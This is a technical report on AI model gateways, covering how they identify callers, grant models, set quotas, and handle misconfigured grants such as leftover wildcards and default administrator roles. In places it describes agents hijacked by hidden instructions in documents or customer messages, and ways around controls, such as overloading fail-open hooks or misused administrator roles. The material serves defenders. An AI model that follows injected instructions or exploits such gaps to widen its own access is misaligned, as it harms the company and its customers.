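# Access grants and quotas for AI models: who may use which model, and how much

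## What a model gateway is and what a grant controls

A model gateway is a service that stands between an organization's people and programs and the AI models they use. It receives each request first, identifies the sender, and checks whether that sender may use the model and has any budget left. If both are true, it forwards the request, adding a secret key that the sender never sees. Software companies sell gateways as products. Microsoft made its Azure AI Gateway generally available in November 2026, according to InfoQ's *Azure AI Gateway Reaches General Availability as a Standalone Service* (2026). Some large firms build their own. PayPal's serves more than 12,000 developers, as Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues report in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026).

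The provider is the company or server that runs a model and bills for it. The caller is the person, program or agent on whose behalf a request reaches the gateway. An agent is a program that calls a model in a loop and acts on the answers, often through tools such as a command line or a database connection. A credential is anything that proves identity or permission.

### The shared key

An organization without a gateway usually starts with one account at one provider. The provider issues an API key, a long secret string sent with each request to identify the account to bill. Someone puts the key into a program, and colleagues copy it into theirs. The copies spread between teams and end up in automated build pipelines and on developers' laptops, where, according to Tailscale's *Centralize LLM access and spending*, they are hard to replace or revoke. (Tailscale sells private networking software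 and a gateway called Aperture.) Every copy gives access to the same models, so a throwaway script can call the most expensive one as easily as the company's main product can. The bill shows only a total for the key. If one copy leaks, the company has to replace all of them, which gives it a reason to delay.

PayPal's engineers describe the same problem at their company. Long-lived keys spread across applications, no one could reliably trace a call to the person who authorized it, and each application logged its traffic and protected its data in its own way.

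Keys leak in large numbers. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding exposed credentials, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that it found 1,275,105 secrets for AI services in public GitHub commits during 2025, 81% more than the year before. It also retested a set of credentials of all kinds that had worked in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes GitGuardian's 2024 total as a vendor's measurement rather than a census, because the result depends on what the detectors recognize and how they treat duplicates. It adds that finding a key in a file does not establish that the key worked or that anybody abused it. The same limits apply to the 2025 count, so the figures support the claim that copied keys often escape but do not measure the rate of actual loss.

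Providers have added their own controls, so a key no longer has to give access to everything on an account. OpenAI lets an organization divide its account into projects, each with its own keys and limits, and an administrator can give a project a list of allowed or blocked models, as OpenAI's *Admin APIs* explains. By default, a user's new key has full permissions within its project, and even a "hard" spending limit takes effect with a slight delay, according to OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform*. Anthropic's equivalent of a project is the workspace. An administrator can restrict a key to one workspace and limit that workspace's monthly spending and its rate of use of each model, though Anthropic's *Workspaces* does not mention a list of permitted models. The default workspace cannot have its own spending limit, according to Anthropic's *Create and manage Workspaces in the Claude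 Console*. *Beyond Training* (2026), a catalogue of controls that act while a model is in use, lists per-project permissions and restrictions on individual models at Google.

A careful organization can do a lot with these settings, but they give it little control over individual callers. OpenAI's rate limits apply to an organization or a project, not to individual users, and Anthropic offers monthly spending limits per person only in the workspace it creates for Claude Code, its coding agent. Each provider also has its own settings, so a company that buys from three providers has to update three sets of rules whenever somebody joins or leaves. A gateway lets the company apply one set of rules across all its providers.

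### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer's coding assistant sends its request to a gateway instead of to the provider. The details differ between products, but the outline is this:

1. The gateway identifies the caller. Aperture asks Tailscale's network which user and device the connection belongs to, so the developer needs no key at all, as Tailscale's *How Aperture works* describes. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, instead expects a "virtual key", a credential that is good only at the gateway.
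2. The gateway reads the name of the model, which in most request formats sits in the body of the request alongside the prompt. PayPal's gateway therefore has to take in the whole body before it can decide anything.
3. It checks whether the caller may use that model. PayPal's gateway gives the same "not found" reply for a forbidden model as for one that does not exist, so that nobody can discover a restricted model by guessing names.
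4. It checks the caller's quota. LiteLLM looks at the budget on the key, then at per-minute limits for the key, the user, the team and the whole server, according to LiteLLM's *Life of a Request*.
5. It adds the provider's key and forwards the request.
6. The provider's answer comes back through the gateway to the caller, often piece by piece as the model writes it.
7. The gateway counts what the request used, works out the cost and records it under the caller's name. Aperture and LiteLLM do this bookkeeping after the answer has gone out, so that it does not slow the caller down.

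The order of the middle steps can vary. LiteLLM checks the budget at the same time as the key, and PayPal's gateway fetches the provider's credential after the access check but before the spending check. The order matters little as long as every check happens before the gateway forwards the request. The gap between steps 4 and 7 matters more, because nobody can know the exact price of an answer until the model has finished writing it. A simple quota check therefore compares past spending with the limit, so a caller with a few cents left can still start a request that costs several dollars.

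All of this applies only to requests that go through the gateway. In a hands-on test of Microsoft's product, Rios (2026), in *A closer look at Microsoft Foundry AI Gateway*, found that, contrary to expectation, connecting the gateway to Foundry, Microsoft's service for running models, did not block direct calls to Foundry. A client with the right permissions could still call the models directly and skip every rule. Rios suggests either closing off the network route or switching off Foundry's keys and leaving only the gateway with permission to call the models. The second remedy fails if an application inherits the old permission from somewhere else. Aperture has a similar gap by design. In its "passthrough" mode, which suits people with personal subscriptions, the client sends its own provider credential, which it can presumably also use outside the gateway.

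### Grants, entitlements and quotas

A grant is a rule that gives named callers a named permission, such as the use of certain models, sometimes with a quota. For example, an Aperture administrator can write a grant that lets a group of engineers use all of Anthropic's Claude models but no others. An Aperture user without a grant cannot use any model. Several grants may apply to one person, and gateways differ in how they match and combine them. An entitlement is what a caller may use after the gateway has combined every rule that applies.

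A quota is a cap on how much a caller or group may consume over a period, measured in requests, tokens or dollars. A token is the unit of text that models process and generate and that providers bill for, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Some quotas reset on a calendar date, and others refill steadily. Whom a quota covers matters as much as its size. Microsoft's *What is AI Gateway?* describes a gateway from Databricks, a data-platform company, that offers limits by endpoint (the address a program calls), by user or by group. A limit on a whole endpoint does not stop one user from consuming the entire quota.

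These rules follow the principle of least privilege, which means each caller gets only the permissions its task needs. The idea is old, but organizations rarely achieve it, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026). Buying a gateway is not enough to achieve it. In the August 2026 public preview of Microsoft's gateway, a single access key gave access to every model and tool on the gateway, according to InfoQ's *Azure API Management Adds Dedicated AI Gateway Tier* (2026). Microsoft advised customers to create one key per application. That helps trace a leak, but each key would still have given access to the whole gateway, just as a shared key would.

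Security engineers distinguish three broad ways of deciding who may do what. Under role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to roles and assigns people or programs to those roles. OpenAI uses this method on its platform, where an organization can create custom roles from individual permissions and assign them to groups of users.

Attribute-based access control allows or denies each request based on facts about the caller, the resource and the circumstances, such as a person's department or the time of day. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji and Wu, 2026) presents a system of this type that allows or blocks an agent's use of tools based on attributes of the parties involved.

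In capability-based access, the caller holds and presents a credential that grants the permission, and can often pass on a narrower version of it. PayPal's gateway slightly resembles this, because the signed credential that an internal platform presents for a user can include a spending cap for an entire workflow.

### Four kinds of damage

A caller can go wrong because someone has stolen its credential, because an agent has read a document containing hidden hostile instructions, or because of an ordinary bug such as an infinite loop. Whatever the cause, it can do four kinds of damage through its access to models.

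The first harm is money spent, and quotas exist mainly to limit it. The second is people using models they should not have access to, such as one the company has released only to a short list of testers. Grants address this second harm most directly.

The third kind is data sent to a provider. A prompt can contain anything the caller was able to read, which at a payments company includes customers' personal and card details. A grant limits which providers can receive the data, since a caller with access to only one company's models cannot send prompts to another's through the gateway. It doesn't control what the caller puts in the prompt, so some gateways also inspect prompts. PayPal's can block a request, remove the sensitive parts or replace them with realistic substitutes, though Sasidharan and colleagues say that detection is probabilistic and reduces exposure without guaranteeing protection.

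The last problem is that one caller can deny service to others. Anthropic sets rate limits per organization, and OpenAI sets them per organization and per project, so one runaway agent can use up the minute's allowance for everyone who shares it. OpenAI also counts failed requests toward the limit, so a program that retries immediately after a refusal prolongs the shortage. A per-caller quota in the gateway helps if it is well below the provider's limit.

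### What a model grant leaves open

A model grant controls only whether an agent may send requests to a model, not what the agent does with its tools. The model returns text, which may include a proposal to run a command or send an email. The agent's software then carries out the proposal, using whatever access it has to the machine or the mail system. An agent restricted to the cheapest model and a budget of one dollar can still delete a database if it has the password.

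Tool access tends to be broad because agents often borrow it from people. According to Tailscale's *What is Aperture?*, Aperture's own agent runs commands on a connected machine with the same privileges as the user who connected it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes an agent that gains roughly 40 tools when a user signs in with a common, broad type of credential for code repositories. Sixteen of those tools can change data, and they work on every repository the user can access.

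A model grant does not settle the more detailed decisions needed to limit an agent properly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates several of these: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what the agent may fill in (such as a payment's recipient or amount), how much of the output goes back to the model, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. Some gateways also handle tools. Microsoft's publishes them alongside models, and Aperture can stop a tool call it classifies as unsafe. PayPal runs a separate system for tools next to its model gateway. But an organization has to write the rules for tools in addition to its model grants.

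### An example company

A hypothetical company has 40 developers and two agents. The code-review agent runs every night, reads the day's changes to the company's software and comments on them. The customer-support agent answers questions from the public and can look up orders. The company pays for two models, a small cheap one and a large expensive one.

With a single shared key, all 42 callers can use both models, and if the bill doubles in March, the finance department cannot tell whether the developers, the code-review agent or a thief caused the increase. With a gateway, the company could grant each developer both models under a personal quota, give the code-review agent the large model under a quota sized for one night's work, and restrict the support agent to the small model. If a customer's message then tricks the support agent into following the customer's instructions, the agent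 cannot reach the large model through the gateway, its spending stops at or slightly above its quota, and the developers can keep working. However, the agent can still look up other customers' orders and include them in prompts or in its reply to the attacker.

### Kinds of evidence

Much of the public information about gateways is product documentation, which describes how a system should behave but seldom how it behaves under attack. Access-control theory can establish what a set of rules permits in the worst case, and measurements of cloud systems compare the permissions people hold with the ones they use. There is less direct evidence, and it consists of controlled experiments on restricting agents, PayPal's account of its own gateway, and incident reports, which mostly cover failures.

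## How a gateway establishes who is calling

Every grant names a caller, so an attacker who can pass as that caller gets everything the grant allows. The four main ways to identify a caller are to check a key the gateway issued, accept a signed statement from the company's login system, recognize the caller's device, and rely on the platform that runs the caller's program to confirm the program's identity. An attacker has to steal something different to defeat each method.

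### Four ways of proving identity

The simplest method is a key that the gateway issues to each user or program, such as LiteLLM's virtual key. A static key does not prove identity, because anyone with a copy can call the service, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from NIST, the US standards agency. Giving each caller a separate key still limits the damage from theft. A stolen key works only at the gateway, under one caller's grants and quota, and an administrator can cancel it without affecting other callers.

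Many companies already have an identity provider, a service such as Okta or Microsoft's Entra where employees log in, and a gateway can rely on it. After a login, the identity provider issues a short signed statement, usually a JSON Web Token. (This kind of token is unrelated to the tokens that model providers bill for.) The statement identifies the person, the service it is meant for and the time it expires. The identity provider signs it with a private key and the gateway checks the signature with the matching public key, so nobody can change the name without invalidating the signature.

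To impersonate the caller, a thief must copy a statement and use it before it expires, or steal the login session that lets the caller's software fetch new ones. Most of these statements are bearer credentials, which anyone holding a copy can present. NIST recommends the DPoP protocol as a defense against many such thefts. Under DPoP, the caller's software signs a proof for each request with its private key, so a copied statement is useless without that key. A thief who controls the whole machine may be able to use both the statement and the key.

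Aperture identifies callers by their device instead of by an API key. Tailscale authenticates each device when it joins the company's private network, so a coding assistant's configuration files contain no usable key to steal. Some assistants won't start without an API key, but Tailscale lets users enter a meaningless placeholder. To impersonate a user, an attacker has to control one of the user's enrolled devices, copy the secrets it uses to join the network, or enroll another device in the user's name.

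This method's weakness is that every program on the device shares the identity. If a developer installs a malicious software package, it can presumably call models as the developer without stealing anything, because its requests reach the gateway over an ordinary connection from the developer's laptop.

A program in a data center has no person to log in for it and often doesn't run on a fixed machine. The platform that runs it can give it a workload identity, a short-lived credential based on what the platform knows about the program, such as the account it runs under. SPIFFE is an open standard for such identities, and systems that use it replace the credentials automatically, so nobody has to store a long-lived secret with the program. PayPal's gateway uses its own workload identity to reach models hosted in the cloud.

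To impersonate a workload, an attacker has to run code inside it, trick the platform into identifying the wrong program as that workload, or copy the credential and use it before the platform replaces it. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) tests a stricter arrangement, in which a credential that grants permissions works only if the right workload presents it. Dantuluri and Sundi built a small broker that checks each of an agent's tool calls, and then attacked it. A stolen credential failed when replayed from another workload, but it worked when they also let the attacker present the victim's workload identity. Binding a credential to a workload therefore protects it only as well as the platform protects workload identities. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a related product, but this result is a limit of their own design and follows from its logic.

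These methods all guard against impersonation. They do not help when an attacker plants instructions in a document that an agent reads, because the agent then sends the attacker's requests under its own identity. The company can still trace the requests to that agent and cut it off, provided the agent does not share its identity with anyone else.

### Verified identity and labels the caller supplies

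A gateway can also accept the caller's stated identity without proof. In June 2026, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, added spending limits to its AI Gateway product. Administrators could set these limits by model, provider or custom attributes such as user and team. The application had to supply the custom attributes as metadata, extra fields attached to the request, and the gateway accepted them without checking, as Cloudflare (2026) acknowledged in its announcement.

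A spending limit based on a label in the request works when programs fill in the label honestly. Suppose a company gives each developer $500 a month. A developer who has spent the $500 can put a colleague's name in the label and spend the colleague's budget. A thief who controls the application can do the same with every developer's name. An agent stuck in a loop would still hit the limit, because that kind of bug does not change the label.

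Cloudflare's newer integration identifies callers by their login rather than by a name they choose. A customer puts its gateway behind Cloudflare Access, a login product that connects to the customer's own identity provider. After Access checks the login, the gateway adds the verified user ID to the request, according to Lu, Johnson and Kumar's *Catching rogue AI behavior with identity-aware analytics*. Administrators can then use the ID in spending limits and routing rules, and the client application no longer has to send one, according to Cloudflare's *Identity-aware controls are now available in AI Gateway*.

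The verified ID appears only on traffic that arrives through the address Access protects, so requests that a company's applications send by an unprotected route still lack it. When Cloudflare opened the integration to all customers as a beta, the integration could give every user a separate budget, but Lu and colleagues wrote that limits and model access based on the identity provider's groups were still to come.

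### Whose identity an agent uses

An agent can have its own identity. In June Cloudflare announced named credentials for individual agents, so that a company could see and cap its code-review bot's usage without affecting its documentation generator. NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it.

A separate identity also makes odd behavior easier to notice, since an agent that summarizes support tickets every three hours behaves more regularly than a person. Cloudflare's analytics compare the cost of each session with the account's own 95th percentile over the previous 30 days. They raise an alert if the session costs more than twice that figure and is among the most expensive 1% in the organization, which meant $200 or more in Cloudflare's traffic. Lu and colleagues justify this comparison with the example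 of an agent that always spends $5 and suddenly spends $50, but a $50 session would not raise an alert at Cloudflare's threshold. A low-spending agent therefore needs a tight quota even if the company has such analytics.

An agent's own identity works well for unattended tasks such as a nightly code review. It works less well when the agent serves many people, because the gateway can identify only the agent. The gateway therefore cannot apply the different permissions of the people who gave the agent its tasks, and the log does not show who asked for what.

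Many agents use their owner's identity. Aperture's own agent, for example, runs commands with its user's access and appears in the log as that user. This takes almost no setup, but someone reading the log may not be able to tell the person's actions from the agent's. NIST warns that the practice undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something. At a model gateway, the agent can also use every model its owner can and use up the owner's whole quota. Aperture does separate the two in one case, when the agent adds a new device to the network with the user's approval. By default, that device carries a label marking it as created by an AI.

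The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets an agent ask the user for more information in the middle of a task. The protocol includes a warning against requesting sensitive information this way, but NIST notes that an agent could still ask for the user's credentials and then use them to impersonate the user.

A credential can instead name both the user, whose permission counts, and the agent, which does the work. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to a service on a user's behalf, supports this through an extension called Token Exchange. A program trades one credential for a new one that records the chain of delegation. A gateway that receives both names can require that the user and the agent each have permission to use a model. It needs a rule to enforce this, because recording the agent's name helps an investigator but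 does not restrict the agent.

### PayPal's mint service

PayPal has internal platforms that run agents and other tools for employees. Each platform sends the gateway requests for many different people, and the gateway needs a trustworthy way to learn which person and which platform a request belongs to. Sasidharan and colleagues describe a "mint" service that supplies a signed credential with both names. It works as follows:

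1. An employee signs in to the platform through the company's single sign-on, and the identity provider issues a signed statement about that login.
2. The platform presents the statement to the mint service, which verifies it and checks that it came from the login process of a registered, active platform.
3. The mint service issues a new signed credential that names the employee and the platform. It can also include labels, such as the name of a workflow and the number of a particular run.
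4. The platform sends this credential with its model requests. The gateway checks the signature itself, using public keys that the mint service publishes, so it does not have to contact the mint service each time.

The employee is the subject of the credential, so PayPal applies that employee's permissions and budget to the request. The platform cannot choose the subject. It identifies itself through the login process, so it has no shared secret that a thief could steal and use to request credentials for arbitrary employees. An attacker who took over a platform could still misuse the statements of people who had signed in to it, but presumably could not obtain credentials for anyone else.

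Labels don't affect which models a request may use or how large its quota is. Each platform has a list of label names it may use, and the mint service rejects any others. Under Cloudflare's earlier limits, an application could charge a request to a different budget by changing a label. If a PayPal platform mislabels a run, the usage reports are wrong, but the spending still counts against the employee who signed in.

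PayPal sets a maximum lifetime for these credentials on each platform, and no credential outlasts the identity provider's statement on which it is based. If the statement expires at 5 p.m. and the platform's maximum is one hour, a credential issued at 3 p.m. lasts until 4 p.m., but one issued at 4:30 p.m. lasts only until 5 p.m. The platform can request new credentials as often as it likes, but none based on that statement will work after 5 p.m. Short lifetimes matter because the gateway checks credentials without contacting the mint service to confirm they are still valid, so a stolen copy would presumably work until it expired. The mint service does not log or store the credentials, so a thief could not find them in its records.

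A credential can carry a spending cap for a workflow, called a workflow budget, which applies to all of the workflow's users together. The mint service keeps the amount within bounds and signs it, so the platform cannot raise it later. Suppose ten employees use a workflow with a budget of $100, and each has $30 left in a personal budget. The workflow stops for any employee whose $30 runs out, and it stops for all ten when their combined spending on it reaches $100. Without the workflow budget, a faulty workflow could spend all $300 left in their personal budgets.

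At PayPal, applications that do not act for a particular person present their own credentials, and the gateway attributes the usage to the registered application. PayPal reserves the mint service for work on behalf of users. All of this is the engineers' own description of their design.

### Agents that share one tag

An administrator setting up many agents may find it easier to give them all one identity. On a Tailscale network, for instance, an administrator can put a tag such as "agents" on a machine, and the tag then replaces a person's name in the network's rules.

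Suppose the example company with 40 developers puts its code-review agent and its customer-support agent under one tag. The code-review agent needs the large model, so the tag's grant has to include it. The support agent, which reads messages from the public, can then use the large model too. If the gateway counts usage by tag, the agents also share a quota. Code review costs up to $40 a night and support up to $10 a day, so the company sets the shared quota at $50 a day. A customer who hijacks the support agent can then spend $50 a day instead of $10, and if they spend it all before the evening, the code review does not run.

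The harm from sharing grows with the number of agents. If ten agents each need $10 a day and share a daily budget of $100, one hijacked agent can spend it all and stop the other nine. An engineer can identify that agent afterwards if the log also records which machine sent each request, but the money will already have been spent. As with a shared provider key, the company cannot cut off one agent without cutting off all of them.

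The same problem can arise inside a single task, because an agent often starts helper agents and passes its own credential to them. Dantuluri and Sundi simulated 2,000 random delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised helper could reach all 8,100 when the main agent passed on a broad credential unchanged, but only 1.5 on average when the broker issued a separate credential for each subtask. These numbers largely follow from the assumptions, since the broad credential covered every action, so their ratio is not an estimate for any real company. The simulation does illustrate how a shared credential exposes more with every tool the company connects, while a separate one exposes only what its subtask needs.

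Administrators can avoid most of the extra work, without sharing identities, by writing one rule for a whole group. The gateway must still identify each member and count its usage separately, as Cloudflare's per-user budgets do for people.

### The state of the standards

Standards bodies have not yet settled how an agent should prove its identity or show whom it is working for. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper on the subject, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST (2026) invited comments until April 2 on the standards that organizations already use for agents and on how to identify, authorize and audit agents.

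The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a November conference talk by Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The listing also includes a planned project to demonstrate how agents can be identified and authorized in practice. But according to the project's own page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the center has not yet decided whether a demonstration is the right format. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"; the concept paper used "AI".) The center has published a summary of the comments and is still collecting feedback, which it will use to make that decision and draft a project description.

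NIST has advised organizations to build on what exists. In its August post, it recommends starting with OAuth and SPIFFE and giving short-lived agents short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials. In September, NIST (2026) completed its guidelines on protecting login and access credentials from misuse. In October, it published a second post on agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

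The more technical proposals are at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's standards. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, but many never become standards, and a draft expires after about six months unless somebody renews it. In the draft *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, Dissanayaka and Senarath (2025) proposed naming the specific agent when asking a user for consent, then requiring the agent to prove its identity before it receives a credential. That draft expired in February 2026 without a successor under the same name.

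The "subject" field in today's OAuth credentials may refer to the user who gave permission, a program acting for itself or an agent acting for somebody (McGuinness, *Standardize act Across Assertion Grants and JWT Access Tokens*). A gateway that misreads the field could charge the wrong budget. Another proposal, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, April 2026), aims to make different kinds of credentials record the user and the agent in the same way. The first version of this draft was set to expire on November 1, 2026.

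Several newer drafts try to combine existing parts into a complete scheme. A July draft by Kasselman and coauthors (2026) treats agents with a user's delegated permission separately from agents with their own permission. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines OAuth extensions to cover evidence of the user's consent and delegation through a chain of agents. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026), proposed in August, identifies each running copy of an agent, binds each credential to its holder and narrows permissions when one agent delegates to another.

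Dantuluri and Sundi compared nine existing standards and technologies with eight requirements for governing agents and found that none met them all. In their view, the main thing missing was a standard way to issue, at each delegation, a short-lived credential that grants less access than the previous one and that only the receiving agent can use. Kumar's draft specifies much of this, but it is one person's proposal and expires in March 2027. For now, a company that wants its gateway to identify both the user and the agent has to build or buy its own scheme, as PayPal did, and another organization's gateway may not be able to interpret its credentials.

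## How grants match callers to models

After a gateway identifies a caller, it determines which models that caller may use. Several rules may apply to one person, such as one for the whole company, one for a team and one for a single model. Aperture adds all the permissions together, LiteLLM generally requires a request to pass every check, and DataRobot, an AI platform with its own gateway, lets a rule about one model replace the rules about its provider. The same mistake can therefore give everyone access to a model in one product and block everyone from it in another.

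The vendors' documentation is detailed enough to work out what a policy permits, but it contains no evidence on whether companies write good policies or whether those policies reduce harm.

### A grant in Aperture

Suppose the example company with 40 developers buys both its models from one provider, which its Aperture settings call "modelco". This grant lets every developer use every modelco model:

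```json
{
  "src": ["group:developers"],
  "app": {
    "tailscale.com/cap/aperture": [
      { "role": "user" },
      { "models": "modelco/**" }
    ]
  }
}
```

The `src` field lists the callers, which can be people, groups or tagged machines. The `role` field makes them ordinary users or administrators. The `models` field holds a pattern that Aperture compares with names of the form "provider/model". The pattern `modelco/large` matches one model, `modelco/**` matches every model from that provider, and `**` matches every model. A pattern with asterisks also covers matching models that an administrator adds later.

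Aperture evaluates each request in five steps, according to Tailscale's *How Aperture grants work*:

1. It identifies the caller from the network connection.
2. It collects every grant whose `src` field matches the caller.
3. It merges the permissions in those grants.
4. It compares the requested model with the merged patterns. If the request uses an alias (a nickname that an administrator has given to a model), Aperture checks the real model behind it.
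5. It allows the request if a pattern matches and refuses it otherwise.

The fourth step prevents an alias from widening access by accident. If the support agent may use only the small model and an administrator points the alias "team-chat" at the large one, Aperture refuses the agent's next request for "team-chat".

Aperture denies access unless a grant allows it, but it has no deny rule. Tailscale took this design from its network access rules, which had an "action" field whose only possible value was "accept". It dropped the field when it introduced grants (Tailscale, *Towards application capabilities*, 2023). To remove someone's access to a model, an administrator has to narrow or delete every grant that provides it.

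A caller may use any model that at least one matching grant covers. In set notation, this is the union of M(g) over all g in G(c), where G(c) is the set of grants that match caller c and M(g) is the set of models that grant g covers. Adding a grant can add models to this union but cannot remove any.

If overlapping grants give a person different roles, such as user and administrator, the higher role applies. If several patterns match the requested model, the most specific one applies, so `modelco/large` takes precedence over `modelco/**`, which takes precedence over `**`. This second rule only selects which matching entry takes effect. It never removes access, so it can't be used to exclude a model from a broader grant.

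An administrator can label a connector, which is Aperture's link to an outside tool or service, and then grant access to everything with that label. The label alone does not limit access, even if it is "restricted".

### One leftover grant

The example company writes one grant for its developers and one for each agent. Suppose an engineer also wrote a grant during last spring's trial, with `*` (everyone) as the source and `**` as the models, and nobody deleted it.

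| Caller | Models under its own grant | Models with the trial grant still in place |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Small and large | Small and large |
| Code-review agent | Large | Small and large |
| Support agent | Small | Small and large |

The support agent's narrow grant now has no practical effect. The most-specific-pattern rule does not help, because a request for the large model matches `**` but not `modelco/small`. If the company adds a third model, both agents will be able to use it immediately.

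The company may not notice an overly broad grant for a long time, because extra permissions, unlike missing ones, don't cause errors that developers report. Tailscale's *Grant access to models* advises administrators to send a test request after a change and confirm that it succeeds. To test a narrow policy, they also need to send a request that should fail, such as one from the support agent to the large model.

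The leftover grant might be outside Aperture's own settings, because administrators can also write grants in the policy file that governs the whole Tailscale network. Aperture combines the two sources, so someone who reviews only one can miss a grant in the other.

Grants in the tailnet policy file need a destination field, `dst`, which grants in Aperture's own settings leave out. If an administrator copies a grant from Aperture's settings without adding `dst`, the policy file accepts it without warning, but the grant does nothing, according to Tailscale's *Aperture grants vs. tailnet policy file grants*. This mistake denies access to the people who needed the grant, but it does not expose a model.

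### The grants Aperture ships with

According to Tailscale's *Aperture configuration reference*, a new Aperture gateway comes with grants that give everyone who can reach it the administrator role, every model and the built-in system tools. This includes tagged machines such as the support agent's. Aperture denies by default, refusing anything no grant allows, but the initial grants allow everything. Until somebody narrows them, the only real restriction is the company's network rules, which decide who can reach the gateway.

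The administrator role and the models come from two separate grants. Tailscale's guide to model access tells administrators to narrow the default but mentions only the models, not the role. A company that follows the guide could restrict its models and still leave all 42 callers as administrators. Giving the support agent the "user" role would not fix this, because the higher role applies when a caller has both.

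An administrator can see organization-wide data and replace the entire configuration, including through a web API. If the support agent is still an administrator and has a tool that can send arbitrary web requests, a customer who hijacks the agent could presumably make it grant itself access to the large model.

To close the gap, the company should first give the administrator role to the few people who need it, then remove the grant that gives it to everyone. Aperture protects against doing these steps in the wrong order by rejecting a change that would remove the administrator role from the person saving the change.

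### External checks that fail open

A grant can name callers and models, but some companies want to base decisions on other facts, such as the content of the prompt. Aperture can send details of a request to an outside service, which returns an instruction to allow, block or change the request. Tailscale calls this a hook. An administrator defines the hook once and refers to it in each grant that needs it.

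If the outside service is down, returns an error, or exceeds the time limit (five seconds by default), Aperture lets the request through, which is called failing open. An administrator can choose to fail closed instead, and Tailscale says Aperture then blocks the request. Hooks that run after the model responds can record what happened but cannot block anything.

Suppose the example company uses a hook to stop the support agent from sending card numbers to the provider. By default the hook fails open, so an attacker could turn off the check by overloading the checking service. Failing closed prevents that, but then the agent stops answering customers whenever the service breaks. The company could define two hooks that call the same service, one for the support agent that fails closed and one for the developers that fails open.

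### Deny rules and inherited policies

DataRobot's gateway has both allow and deny rules. An administrator can attach them at three levels: the provider that runs a model, the publisher that created it, and the model itself. Each rule applies to the whole organization, a group or one user. DataRobot's *LLM gateway permissions and evaluation* describes two steps:

1. The gateway looks for rules on the model. If there are none, it looks at the publisher, and then at the provider. It uses the first level that has any rule and ignores the others. If no level has a rule, it refuses the request.
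2. At that level, it refuses the request if any deny rule matches the caller. Otherwise it allows the request if an allow rule matches, and refuses it if none does.

Suppose the example company moves to DataRobot and puts the support agent in a group called "support". It allows the whole organization at the provider level. On the large model, it allows the organization but denies the support group. Adding another broad allow rule on the provider would not give the agent access to the large model, because the gateway never reaches the provider's rules. Adding one on the large model would not work either, because the deny rule would override it.

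If the large model's only rule denies the support group, nobody can use the model. The gateway stops at the model's own rules, which don't allow the developers, and never checks the provider-level rule that does. DataRobot's documentation warns about this mistake.

Adding an allow rule to a model can also unintentionally admit callers who were denied at the provider level. Suppose a company allows the organization at the provider level but denies its contractors. If an administrator later adds a rule to one model that allows the whole organization, the contractors can use that model, because they belong to the organization and the gateway no longer applies the rule that denied them. To keep them out, the administrator has to repeat the deny rule on the model.

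Exceptions are also awkward, because a deny rule for a group overrides a personal allow rule for one of its members at the same level. DataRobot's *LLM gateway management* recommends leaving the organization-wide rule unset and allowing only the groups that need access, which makes the policy closely resemble a set of Aperture grants. The management page also shows which level decided each model's policy, so an administrator can see when a rule no longer has any effect.

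Inherited rules cover models that nobody in the company has reviewed. According to DataRobot, its "fast-track" option automatically makes a provider's newest models available under the existing policies. A wildcard grant in Aperture also covers new models, but only after an administrator adds them to the provider's list.

In Aperture, adding a grant never removes anyone's access, so a new grant cannot cause an outage. But to be sure that the support agent cannot use the large model, an administrator has to check every grant that matches the agent. In DataRobot, the administrator has to check only the rules at one level, but adding a single rule there can give or remove access for the whole company.

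### Keys with their own lists of models

Some gateways attach permissions to the key that a program presents. In LiteLLM, each virtual key has a list of permitted models. If the key belongs to a team, the team has its own list, and a request normally has to pass both checks. A key that permits only model A in a team that permits only model B cannot call either, according to LiteLLM's *How Key-Based Auth Works*. A broad list left in place does less damage than in Aperture because the other list still applies.

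In LiteLLM, an empty model list imposes no restriction. If neither a key nor the team or user it belongs to has any models listed, the key can call any model on the gateway unless some other check stops it. This is dangerous because an administrator might expect a new key with no models listed to be unable to call any.

LiteLLM can also put models into named access groups. Adding a model to a group gives it to every key that has the group, without changing the keys. Some groups can give a key models that its team's list leaves out, so an administrator checking which models a key can use has to look up its groups as well as the two lists.

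LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, has a gateway in beta that uses only the most specific policy when several apply. A policy for one API key overrides a policy for a user or workspace, so a company can give a single key access to a premium model. If no policy applies, all models are available, even if the company simply forgot to write one.

Workato, a company that sells automation software, attaches its keys to routes instead of models. A route is a named destination, and each key works with one or more routes. Workato's *Model Gateway* says that a route may send every request to the same model or use rules to select a model based on factors such as the request's complexity. An administrator can replace the model behind a route without changing any application.

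This convenience means that a key's permissions can change without any change to the key. If an administrator points a route at a more powerful model, every program with a key for that route presumably gets the new model, whereas Aperture would check the caller's grants again. If a route sends complex requests to the large model, a caller may be able to reach that model just by asking a harder question.

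### Reasons to restrict a model

The simplest reason to restrict a model to certain callers is price. LiteLLM's *Model Access Groups* lists restricting expensive models to specific teams as one use of the feature. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialized in security work, costs $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*, an entry in a software directory. At those prices, a request with 50,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens would cost $1.50. A quota would also limit total spending, but a grant keeps callers from using an expensive model for tasks that a cheaper one can handle.

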